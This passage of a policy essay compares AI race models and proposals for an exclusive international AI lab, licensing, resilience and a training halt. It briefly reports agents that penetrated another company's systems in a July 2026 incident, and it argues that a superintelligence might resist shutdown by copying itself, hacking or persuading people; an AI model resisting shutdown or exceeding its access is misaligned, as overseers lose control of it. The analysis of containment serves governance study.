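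There is a little evidence that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and that those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. This is modest support, since participants in a game have far less to lose than the head of an AI company.

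### Restraint without a merger

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can restrain themselves out of self-interest. In between, both racing and restraint are possible, and a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do.

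This weakens the case for a merger where the danger is greatest, provided the firms recognise that danger. But the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so two companies may accept a risk that is far too high for everybody else. Self-interest could fail to restrain them across a wide range of dangers that the public would want to avoid. Restraint also becomes harder if firms can hide their most capable internal models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

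Fudenberg and Koh thus find a benefit in openness, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found a danger. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that information about rivals has two opposing effects. One is that states compete less when they discover they are far apart. The results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close can encourage risk-taking when no restraint is in place, but once rivals have agreed to slow down, each needs to see whether the other is complying.

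Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, imagines three labs racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting organisation, and Gan uses them as illustrations rather than estimates. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving early but takes account of only a third of the danger its speed adds. With two labs the risk is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. A common rule could set the share of computing power that all three labs spend on making AI more capable. If the rule set that share at the level best for them jointly, the transition would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%.

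Those three labs never merge. In Gan's formula, a lone lab would have exactly the same incentive to slow down as three labs under the common rule, so the labs don't need to merge if somebody can enforce the rule. Without enforcement, each lab would gain by speeding up again, and one lab slowing down alone would achieve much less.

### Five developers or one

Having fewer developers could substantially reduce the risk of catastrophe even if competition had no effect on their behaviour. Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers each train one dangerous system, and each system has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. If one joint lab instead trains a single system with the same 2% risk, the chance is 2%. The joint lab would have to be almost five times as dangerous as an ordinary developer before the change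 increased the overall risk.

The reduction in risk comes from having fewer dangerous training runs. If a joint lab did five, each with an independent 2% risk, the combined risk would be back at 9.6%.

Failures may not be independent either. AI developers use similar methods, so their models may share flaws. If failures were perfectly correlated, either all five developers would fail or none would, and the risk would be 2% whether there were five developers or one. If about half of each developer's risk came from a flaw they all share, the total risk from five developers would be about 5.9%, and moving to one lab would reduce it by 3.9 percentage points rather than 7.6.

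One determined outsider could weaken the argument more. If a rival stays out of the agreement and both it and the joint lab have a 2% risk, the total is 4.0%, still much lower than the 9.6% with the original five. But competition may make both of them less careful. If each one's risk rises to 5%, the total is 9.8%, slightly higher than with the original five.

### Why governments too

A ban on companies alone would leave governments free to hire the same scientists, buy the same chips and continue the race. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China would each have an incentive to spend less on alignment and control for fear of falling behind. In their view, each state faces an existential threat if the other gets powerful AI first, because the state that comes second could be annihilated in a war. A state that was falling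 behind might also attack before its rival's lead became permanent. In the race model, enmity above 1 means that a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success, and enmity between military rivals could be that high.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. This prediction isn't based on any recorded decision of that kind, but it is plausible enough to make a blanket exemption for governments hard to defend, especially since people all over the world would bear the risk.

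Goldstein and Salib argue that the United States and China could not end their race by promising to share every new model, even though models are easy to copy, because neither could trust the other not to build a better one in secret and hand over an inferior version. A promise to train carefully would have the same problem. A government can require a company to let outsiders inspect it, but a government that trains a model in a classified programme regulates itself, and the public may not know that the programme exists.

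These are reasons to apply the same rule to governments and companies, but they do not show that the rule should allow only one joint lab to train the most capable models. Goldstein and Salib themselves want a joint lab that stays ahead of all others, but they do not ask for it to be the only one.

### Licensing, with inspectors inside the companies

Under a licensing system, companies would continue to do the dangerous training, and government inspectors would check on them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how governments could build such a system in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they might have to submit a safety case and wait for approval, as organisations already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. Large data centres would report how they used their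 chips, and inspectors would check the reports against the machines. One proposal is to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, because a chip that failed to reply in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. Companies that refused to take part would lose access to the large numbers of advanced chips they need.

Licensing requires approval before a training run, which answers much of the complaint that checks come too late. It also keeps several groups working on safety, and even Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of approaches would probably make faster progress than a centralised one. A single country can also start licensing without waiting for a treaty. Defenders of licensing can accept that rivalry tempts companies to cut corners, but they argue that good supervision could keep the temptation in check without removing the rivals.

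How well this works depends on what the licence covers. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan's model implies that such an agreement would not slow the race. Even if every lab had to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%, partly because the labs would respond by racing faster. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%. These numbers are again illustrative, but they suggest that an inspector with no power over the pace of development may achieve much less than the public expects.

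Permitting only one lab would also simplify part of the inspector's job. Outside the joint lab, an inspector would only have to check that no large training run was taking place. An inspector inside a licensed company has to judge whether a run is safe, often with help from the company's own specialists. The outside investigators of the July attack had six days at OpenAI and more transcripts than they could read, which suggests how hard this is. Somebody would still have to judge whether the joint lab's own runs were safe, but in one place and without competitors' trade secrets getting in the way.

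Licensing seems better for systems whose dangers inspectors can assess before the training run. CIGI largely agrees, since its second tier is a licensing system. The case for allowing only one joint lab is stronger where a mistake could be irreversible and inspectors could not reliably recognise it in time.

### One national project

Belfield also compares three ways to organise the most advanced training: private companies, a single national project, and a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies. A national project ranks first for security, because a state can vet staff and protect buildings and networks more strictly than a company can. It ranks second for safety, legitimacy and feasibility, and last for avoiding conflict, avoiding an adversarial race and preventing misuse by whoever controls the AI. The allied partnership ranks first on five of these seven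 criteria but last on feasibility. Belfield presents the rankings as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

The United States could start a national project without China's permission, but a global joint lab would need China to agree. Belfield considers a joint project between the two countries "neither feasible nor desirable", partly because of the danger of espionage. Defenders of a national or allied project can agree that AI is dangerous in anyone's hands, but they think a builder with a comfortable lead would be safe enough, and they reject the conclusion that the safest builder is one with no rival.

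The race models give them some support. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows every team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety. A team that is far ahead therefore takes more care. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival will not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

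The United States and China probably don't meet those conditions. Both have capable developers, and Goldstein and Salib argue that they have strong reasons to fear each other. In the race experiment, people who were behind took more risks. A lead may not last, because a rival could close the gap at once by stealing the weights. A national project with a large, secure lead might have time for safety work, but starting one could convince the other side that it has to race.

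### An outright ban

A ban on all dangerous training would be simpler than permitting one joint lab, since any run above the limit would be a violation and there would be no official lab for spies to steal from. Supporters of a ban can accept everything said above about rivalry and still oppose the joint lab, because a lab without competitors may still not know how to build the system safely. CIGI accepts this argument for the most dangerous systems, which it places in a fourth tier, so the disagreement is partly about how many systems belong there.

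Goldstein and Salib reject AI disarmament because countries would lose civilian benefits as well as military ones. A state that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on schools or hospitals, but a state that gives up advanced AI also gives up the medical and scientific advances that the same models could bring. This is a strong objection to banning all advanced AI. It is weaker against a ban on a narrow class of systems that nobody can control, because the benefits of those systems depend on their doing what people want.

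### Resilience instead of restriction

The alternatives so far all try to stop the wrong people from building dangerous AI. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, proposes focusing instead on making society better able to withstand it. They expect AI to resemble electricity or the internet, whose effects spread over decades as organisations learned to use them. On this view, a more capable model does not quickly gain more power in the world, so people have time to notice problems and respond.

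Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that restrictions on who may build AI can last. As computing gets cheaper and knowledge spreads, governments would need ever more intrusive measures to limit who has the technology. A society that relied on such limits would also be poorly prepared when somebody else got a dangerous model. They would rather strengthen defences where attacks do damage, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws, and improve incident reporting. They also dispute that competition always erodes safety. In self-driving cars, for example, developers with poor safety records lost ground to more careful ones.

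The self-driving example is a useful correction to the race models, but customers and local regulators could see the crashes and blame the company responsible. A developer whose model has a small chance of causing a global catastrophe may have a spotless record until the catastrophe happens, so customers have little reason to punish it beforehand.

Resilience does have a clear advantage over exclusivity against misuse, because it still works after exclusivity fails and an outsider obtains a dangerous model. CIGI's rule could even hinder resilience. Only the joint lab could run third-tier systems, so a hospital or a software company could not use one to look for weaknesses in its own defences. The joint lab would have to do that work for them, or share the results without sharing the model.

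Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with advocates of a joint lab mostly about speed. They reject the premise that one training run could cause worldwide harm before ordinary defences had time to adapt. The July attack partly supports each side. The damage was limited, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, and better security would have prevented much of it. But the agents got deep into another company's systems within days, and OpenAI took more than a week to understand what they were doing. Better defences would help with or without a joint lab, but they could replace it only if attacks and failures of control left people enough time to respond.

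## How do the proposed joint labs differ?

A treaty that creates a joint lab has to settle which states belong to it, what everyone else gives up, what the lab builds, who runs it and who gets the benefits. CIGI's 2024 paper leaves much of this open, and other proposals differ widely. Hausenloy and colleagues propose a lab called MAGIC, which would be a worldwide monopoly. Forethought's research note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) outlines a project by the United States and other democracies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Goldstein and Salib would merge a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one. Belfield would have the United States build frontier models with its allies and Western companies.

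| Proposal | Members | What outsiders lose | What the lab builds | Who decides | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues' CIGI lab | States that join the protocol | The right to train or run third-tier systems | Third-tier systems, plus safety research | A council of states, voting rule left open | Left to a possible separate protocol |
| Hausenloy and colleagues' MAGIC | Any state that signs | The right to train above a compute threshold | AI that is safe by design | Not specified | All members, "equitably" |
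| Forethought's project | Nine founding democracies, others by buying shares | The right to do most frontier training | AGI, then superintelligence | Shareholding states, with 52% for the US | Shareholders, plus states that comply |
| Goldstein and Salib's lab | The US and China | Nothing | The world's best general model, in two versions | The two governments, rule not specified | The US and China, about equally |
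| Belfield's partnership | The US, its allies and Western companies | First call on the newest AI chips, perhaps all access to them | Frontier models | The US, after consulting the others | Participants, the US most |

### MAGIC's four features

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective, and they admit a limitation of each feature.

From the start, only MAGIC could research AI beyond a set level of capability, and a training run anywhere else above a set amount of computation would be illegal. Member states would order the cloud-computing companies that supply most AI developers to block such runs. To make the ban last, they would also have to track advanced chips and withhold them from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could carry on as before. CIGI's scheme is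 more flexible, since it might reserve nothing for the joint lab if AI advances slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that computation is only a rough measure of capability. As algorithms improve, smaller runs will produce stronger models, so MAGIC's limit would have to keep falling.

The lab's scientists would also look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits, whereas companies now train ever larger versions of current models. They would first try to build a provably safe system that matched the models of the day, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would then add capability slowly, and stop if they could not prove the next system safe. Hausenloy and colleagues mention two possible starting points: building limited systems that imitate human reasoning, and separating the part of a system that models the world from the part that plans and acts.

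They expect such designs to be weaker than ordinary models trained with more computation, and they call this gap a "safety tax". This is one reason they want the lab to be exclusive, since customers would otherwise buy the stronger product. But they admit that there is little empirical evidence that safer architectures work. A monopoly would give safe-by-design AI time to mature if it is possible but uncompetitive, but if it is impossible, MAGIC's members will have paid for a lab that never completes its first task.

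Safety research could also make AI more dangerous. If MAGIC's scientists learned to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller opaque network, somebody who obtained the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them far more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states, so members might never see the results of work they finance.

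MAGIC's facility would be among the most secure on Earth. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and its scientists would work in separate compartments and undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring". They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and could not do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral site, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China.

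They cite the Manhattan Project as proof that large secrets can be kept. The American programme to build the atomic bomb employed 130,000 people at its peak and hid its purpose from the public, but it is an awkward precedent because the Soviet Union had spies inside it. Belfield describes the physicist Klaus Fuchs as perhaps the most important of them. Fuchs was a citizen of Britain, an American ally, and a lab with dozens of member states would have to guard against spies from far more allied countries.

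Secrecy and centralisation would probably slow the research too. As a compromise, Hausenloy and colleagues consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. This would restore some variety of approach without reviving commercial rivalry. However, if each lab trained its own systems, the number of dangerous training runs would rise again.

The collective part of the plan offers every state a share of the results. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products to be scientific tools like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Once such a tool had passed safety checks, MAGIC could give it to each additional member at almost no cost. General-purpose systems would come later, and the paper says only that the money they earned should be divided equitably.

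The ban works better with more members, but every extra government with access to the lab is another possible source of leaks. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many states join the ban but far fewer people join the most advanced research. A small country might therefore give up the right to train advanced AI without having any scientists in the lab. They think economic benefits and a safer world would still make membership worthwhile. A government can't easily judge whether they are right, because their paper contains no voting rule and expressly leaves aside the plan's political feasibility.

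### CIGI's second paper

In *A Joint International AI Lab*, published by CIGI a year after its treaty proposal, Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy (2025) concentrate on the lab itself, which was one of five institutions in the 2024 scheme. They compare it with a national "AGI Manhattan Project" and consider its functions, its governance and the protection of its research. They also discuss how the lab should identify and respond to global security threats from advanced AI. This emergency role is a large addition to the training and safety research that the earlier paper gave the lab.

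For governance and daily operations, they draw on Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment facilities where scientists study the deadliest pathogens. These labs are a better guide than the 2024 paper's nuclear plants for running a building where people deliberately handle something dangerous, because they have routines for who may enter, what may leave and what to do after an accident.

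They are a poor precedent for restricting work to one lab, though, because many countries have such laboratories and no treaty reserves the most dangerous pathogens for a single international site.

### Who gets to decide

Forethought's note is much more specific about power, though it warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong in places. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential, but the note leaves it out of the founding group in the hope that China would then be more willing to join. China and other states could become ordinary members by buying shares and accepting the rules.

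The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, which states set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Countries' votes would be proportional to their share of the investment. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for all countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other states, companies and individuals, but only states could vote.

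With 52%, the United States could make most decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as what values to train into an AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds (six) of the nine founders. Any four founders could therefore block a major decision, even though eight of the nine together hold only 15% of the shares.

Without the founders' veto, the United States could be able to make major decisions alone. If companies bought all the shares on offer, they would have no votes, so only the states' 77% would count. The American share of the votes would then be 52/77, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. Yet the draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' veto. The omission is easy to correct, but it shows how a small change in drafting could give the United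 States control of the project.

Forethought also suggests physical safeguards. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have a switch that could shut the data centres down. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a piece, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures guard against the country with the most machines seizing the finished AI, which a voting rule can't prevent.

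Belfield expects American allies to accept less control. He considers requiring consensus, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. All three could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted, so he thinks it would more likely keep the final decision and only notify or consult its partners. The computers would be in the United States, protected by its security services.

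His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the cost and received different levels of access, although he notes that it became notorious for delays and overspending. Allies would have influence because they could object or leave, especially at the start, when the project still needed their money, talent and chip-making equipment. A state that withdrew after the money was spent would leave the machines in the United States.

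Goldstein and Salib's lab would have only two governments to satisfy. They give no rule for settling disagreements between the two, and rely instead on each side getting about the same thing. The lab would produce American and Chinese versions of one base model, each adapted to the country's politics and values. The two countries would also split their inference compute (the computing power used to run AI models) roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib include this split because a finished model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies of it.

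That division would be a very large concession by the United States. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. If the same shares hold for inference, splitting the two countries' combined capacity equally would give each 45% of the world total. The United States would have to give up two-fifths of its capacity, and China's would triple. The countries could also reach parity by building more in China, but China would need five times its present capacity even if American capacity did not grow.

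### What the labs would build, and who could take it home

MAGIC is the only one of these labs whose first job would be to reproduce existing capabilities more safely. Goldstein and Salib want their lab to stay ahead of every other lab. Forethought's lab would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and would eventually build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

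Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. It hopes that a decisive lead would let the project slow down at the most dangerous moments, when even a few months' pause could be very valuable. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives this some support. But the project would have less time to learn how to control AGI before it arrived, and the members would have to use their lead to slow down after spending heavily to get it.

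Companies would remain central to most of the designs. Forethought's project would hire one or more of them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. Belfield wants chip makers, cloud companies and AI developers as partners, partly because they have the expertise and partly because he thinks the American government could neither afford to buy them out nor easily force them to cooperate. Goldstein and Salib would create their lab by merging companies, and they suggest OpenAI and China's DeepSeek. The same engineers might well train the next model under these plans, but the plans would change who paid them, who could stop them and who owned the result.

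The proposals also differ on what happens to a finished model. CIGI's rule would never let a third-tier model leave the joint lab. Belfield would allow two arrangements. Users in participating countries could send requests to a model kept at the central site, or the partnership could securely transfer the weights to licensed companies and public agencies, which would adapt the model for local use. He compares the second arrangement to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that nobody copied the model or trained dangerous abilities into it.

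The uranium comparison helps show why inspectors would be needed, but it makes their job sound easier than it would be. Inspectors can weigh the fuel a power station has left, but checking what remains wouldn't reveal a theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. Each licensed organisation would also be another place where weights could be stolen.

Goldstein and Salib go further and give both countries a version of the best available model by default. This serves their aim of preventing either country from dominating the other, but it does much less to contain a model that nobody can control, since two versions would be in use from the start. The joint lab could still be more careful during training than two rivals would be, as Goldstein and Salib expect. But their plan assumes that the finished model will be safe enough for two governments to use, and they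 suggest no test for whether it is.

### Which designs bar others, and which compete with them

For both MAGIC and the CIGI lab, the treaty that creates the lab would also bar companies and governments, including members' own state programmes, from training the most capable models elsewhere.

Forethought's project would bar most frontier training inside member states, although it could permit a large run that would not make the model able to automate AI research. It would give other countries strong incentives to stop frontier training instead of banning it. A non-member that stopped would be in good standing, and would receive a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. A non-member that kept training frontier models would lose all AI-related trade with the members. The project's exclusivity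 would depend on China, because the project would have close to a world monopoly if China complied but would be in a race with China if it refused.

Belfield says his partnership would not ban private training. After a successful pilot, chip makers would sell their most advanced chips first to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Companies could join, train smaller models or build on the partnership's models. Restricting chip sales this way could be nearly as effective as a ban, because a company cannot do the largest training runs without those chips. But it would take effect gradually, since companies would keep the chips they had already bought.

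The race with China would also continue under the partnership. Belfield rules out Chinese membership and wants export controls to keep China behind. He would reassure Beijing by sharing some information about training runs and test results, and the partnership might eventually accept arms-control inspections. He argues that hiding a training run or planning a surprise attack would be harder in a joint project than in a national one, because so many participants would have to know. This could make the race less dangerous, but one government would still make the decisions while trying to stay ahead of a rival.

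Goldstein and Salib's lab would not stop other American and Chinese companies from training frontier models. It would try to beat them by hiring the best researchers and amassing the largest stock of chips. It would therefore do more to reduce rivalry between the two states than rivalry between companies. It would also solve the problem of secret projects only while it stayed ahead. Goldstein and Salib would have both governments channel their AI investments into the lab, which would leave less money for a secret rival, but someone would still have to verify that the governments had done so.

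### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Politicians and researchers often call all of these ideas a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is a physics laboratory near Geneva whose members pool money and expertise. According to Chatham House, the London think tank, this let them do science on a scale that no country could have managed alone. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN's control of its own accelerators as a precedent for MAGIC. But CERN holds its position because its machines are so expensive, and no treaty stops another country from building a larger collider. Belfield adds that CERN's physics has no significant military use, which makes it much easier for rival states to share.

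RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found no consistent view of the form, function or purpose of a CERN for AI, and sorted the existing ideas into five concepts. To estimate the value of each, it proposed using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that analyses the competition an organisation faces from rivals, newcomers and substitutes, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers. The tool suits a lab that has competitors, but would be much less useful for assessing one whose competitors were illegal.

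Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* sets out some of the choices that the phrase "CERN for AI" leaves open. Such a project could start from scratch or build on private companies. It could take over the development and deployment of AI or operate alongside others doing the same work. Its founders would also have to decide how to make money from its inventions and in what order to do everything. Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, offers his own vision for the project, but he doubts whether he should keep using the term, which he only slightly prefers to "Manhattan Project for AI".

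Many of the proposed labs are research institutes that would leave companies free to train what they like. The AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues described in 2023 would have its own engineers and substantial computing power, but would obtain models through agreements with the companies that built them. It would not have to be an intergovernmental body, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society. *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (Frazier, 2024) argues that an international research body would have the best chance of detecting AI's risks and identifying its benefits, and that research should take priority over regulation while the technology is young. An exclusive lab is close to the opposite of that proposal, because it depends on one of the strictest regulations anyone has proposed for AI.

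*CERN for AI*, a larger European proposal from the International Center for Future Generations, would have €30–35 billion spent over three years on several approaches to trustworthy AI. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the centre suggests keeping the most sensitive research under strict security and partnering with companies on the more open work. It thinks the lab could soon overtake the industry leaders, which invest far more in capability than in safety. That is plausible for safety research but much less so for training the most capable models, since Belfield expects the data centre for a frontier run in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

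Other plans are openly meant to compete. Public AI (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI", a frontier lab that countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia would build with private partners on open infrastructure. It would be an alternative to the United States and China. The name is more accurate than "CERN" because Airbus, which became the largest company in its industry, was backed by several European countries to compete with American aircraft makers.

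The blueprint with the figures on computing capacity, by Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), including Yoshua Bengio, has a similar aim. It is for "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that could otherwise end up depending on foreign AI or falling behind. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary, these countries could feasibly build competitive frontier models by pooling their computing power, talent and data. All countries other than the United States and China together have only about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity, less than a seventh of the American total. But several companies share that American total, so a well-organised partnership might come close to matching one of them.

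If the blueprint succeeded, it would add another serious competitor at the frontier. In most versions of the race models, an extra competitor makes everyone less careful. A government therefore cannot support the blueprint for the reasons that CIGI and Hausenloy and colleagues give for a joint lab, though it could still support it for the blueprint's own purpose, which is to keep mid-sized countries from depending on others.

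In September 2026, governments were funding research without granting a monopoly. Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", a new kind of system that it intends to be trustworthy from the start. This resembles the research that Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to do, but LawZero has no monopoly to protect it while it catches up.

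A week later, Canada and 19 other countries called on members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution for AI. It would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). Most of these duties belong to the agency in CIGI's scheme, and none of them requires a joint lab.

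## Why might the joint lab have to hold back from the most powerful training runs?

CIGI's second claim is that even the joint lab should hold back from some training runs, because an AI system is no easier to control when many governments own it. Exclusivity removes the rivals who might tempt the lab to cut corners, but some dangers remain even when a developer is careful. The lab should therefore not build a system until somebody finds a reliable way to control it.

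Armstrong and colleagues' race model helps separate the danger of racing from the danger of inadequate safety methods. Suppose the best known methods reach a safety level of only 0.9, where 1 is completely safe. Two bitterly hostile teams who know neither their own capability nor each other's would still choose a level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Replacing them with one careful lab would reduce that to 10%. Even a very patient lab couldn't reduce it further until researchers found better methods.

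*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* rejects the plan of building a superintelligence and switching it off at the first sign of trouble. Whatever its aims, such a system would have a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it could not achieve them once it was off. It might copy itself across the internet, hack into critical systems to gain leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. A joint lab with no internet connection could make copying and hacking much harder. Persuasion is harder to rule out, since somebody has to read the system's output for it to be useful.

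That argument is about systems nobody has built, and OpenAI did stop its agents in July 2026 once it understood what they were doing. But if the argument is right, the lab's last chance to stop comes before the system reaches that level.

### Why limit training as well as release?

A model can do harm before anyone releases it, as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face did. A milder rule that let the joint lab train any model and restricted only releases would not prevent such harm.

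The lab would also have strong reasons to use its models internally. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point out that training a model typically takes many times more computing power than running it, so a lab that has just trained one can run many copies. Those copies could work on AI research around the clock. The lab might then soon have a much stronger system than the one its members had approved.

Once a model has been trained, somebody has to guard its weights for as long as they are dangerous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is to undo a training run. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. They estimate that between 50 and 100 models were already larger than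 their proposed limit in mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these models, and Scher and colleagues concede that no agreement could now stop people from using them.

Another argument for holding back is that once a system capable of catastrophic harm exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new systems, which takes more invasive measures. If the lab never trains such a system, governments don't need those extra measures.

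A limit on training will block some systems that would have been harmless. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base limits on what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

### A dilemma for an exempt lab

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above a certain size but exempts the joint lab. Opponents can object to this exemption whether the limit is low or high. If the limit is low enough that a larger run would certainly be safe, governments will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure larger runs are safe, the joint lab shouldn't do them either, because an uncontrollable AI could escape from an international lab just as it could from a company or an army.

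The joint lab might also have to hold back for political reasons. A government can tell its citizens that nobody may do the most powerful training runs, even to cure cancer, because everyone could die. It would struggle to persuade them that, because these runs are dangerous, a more responsible organisation should do them on their behalf.

A ban can survive exceptions, though the political point has some force. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 parties and some narrow exemptions, according to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a sample treaty accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The joint lab's members would also have a say in what it did, as they would not with a foreign company.

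If governments want to exceed a low limit, enforcing it is a problem whether or not a joint lab is exempt. The lab might even relieve some of the pressure to exceed it by carrying out the most valuable projects for its members.

The worry about a high limit is more serious, but it depends on a system being equally dangerous whoever has it, and some systems are not. If a model reliably follows instructions and can design a pathogen, for example, the danger comes from who gives the instructions and who might steal the weights. A well-guarded lab with vetted staff could therefore be much safer than a company with millions of customers.

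An agent might sometimes misbehave but still be containable if people keep it off the internet, approve each important action and spend months testing it. A company with rivals close behind might skip some of that work, and a lab without rivals would have less reason to. CIGI's third tier rests on the assumption that there are systems like this, which are too risky for companies but tolerable if handled carefully.

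### How wide is the third tier?

The width of the third tier depends on how much safer the joint lab would be than a company. Suppose, for illustration, that the world will accept a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe from any one system, and that the joint lab's precautions cut the risk from each system to a tenth. The third tier would then contain systems with between a one in 1,000 and a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe if a company built them. Companies could build safer systems under licence, and riskier ones would be too dangerous even for the lab. If the lab's precautions only halved the risk, the tier would end at one in 500.

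Uncertainty alone doesn't eliminate the third tier, although the dilemma suggests that it does. If regulators follow CIGI's advice to use the most cautious reasonable estimate of risk, and that estimate is ten times the best guess, every system looks ten times as dangerous, whether a company or the joint lab builds it. The third tier then covers weaker systems but is as wide as before. It disappears only if the joint lab is no better than a company at handling the system.

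Some evidence suggests that how a model is handled makes a large difference today, since OpenAI's ordinary product safeguards could cut one model's attempted attacks more than 100-fold. But a company made that improvement, so we can't infer from this figure how much safer a joint lab would be than a well-run company.

Careful handling probably also helps less as systems become more capable. Isolation works only if the model can't escape, and approving each action works only if the approver understands it. With a system far beyond human understanding, the joint lab might do little better than anyone else, which would leave the third tier empty at that level.

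The lab could also pass through the tier quickly. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If risk rose in proportion to the computation a run would have needed under the old methods (another invented assumption), a lab that did one run of the same size each year, using the latest methods, would cross the tenfold range in about two years and then have to shrink its runs or stop.

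Careful handling does make some dangerous systems safer, so the dilemma fails as a general argument against a joint lab. But it shows that the lab's exemption from the training restrictions should have an upper limit.

### The case that nobody should build it yet

Scher and colleagues think no lab should be exempt from a halt at this stage. They reject a joint global project as an inadequate response to AI risk, along with licensing, stronger defences and racing ahead of rivals. They argue that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. They would stop progress towards superintelligence until that problem is solved, which could take decades.

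Supporters of holding back argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, since industries such as nuclear power take strict precautions against far smaller risks. The 10% figure comes from expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38% of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Their answers show how worried they were but don't measure how often AI projects fail.

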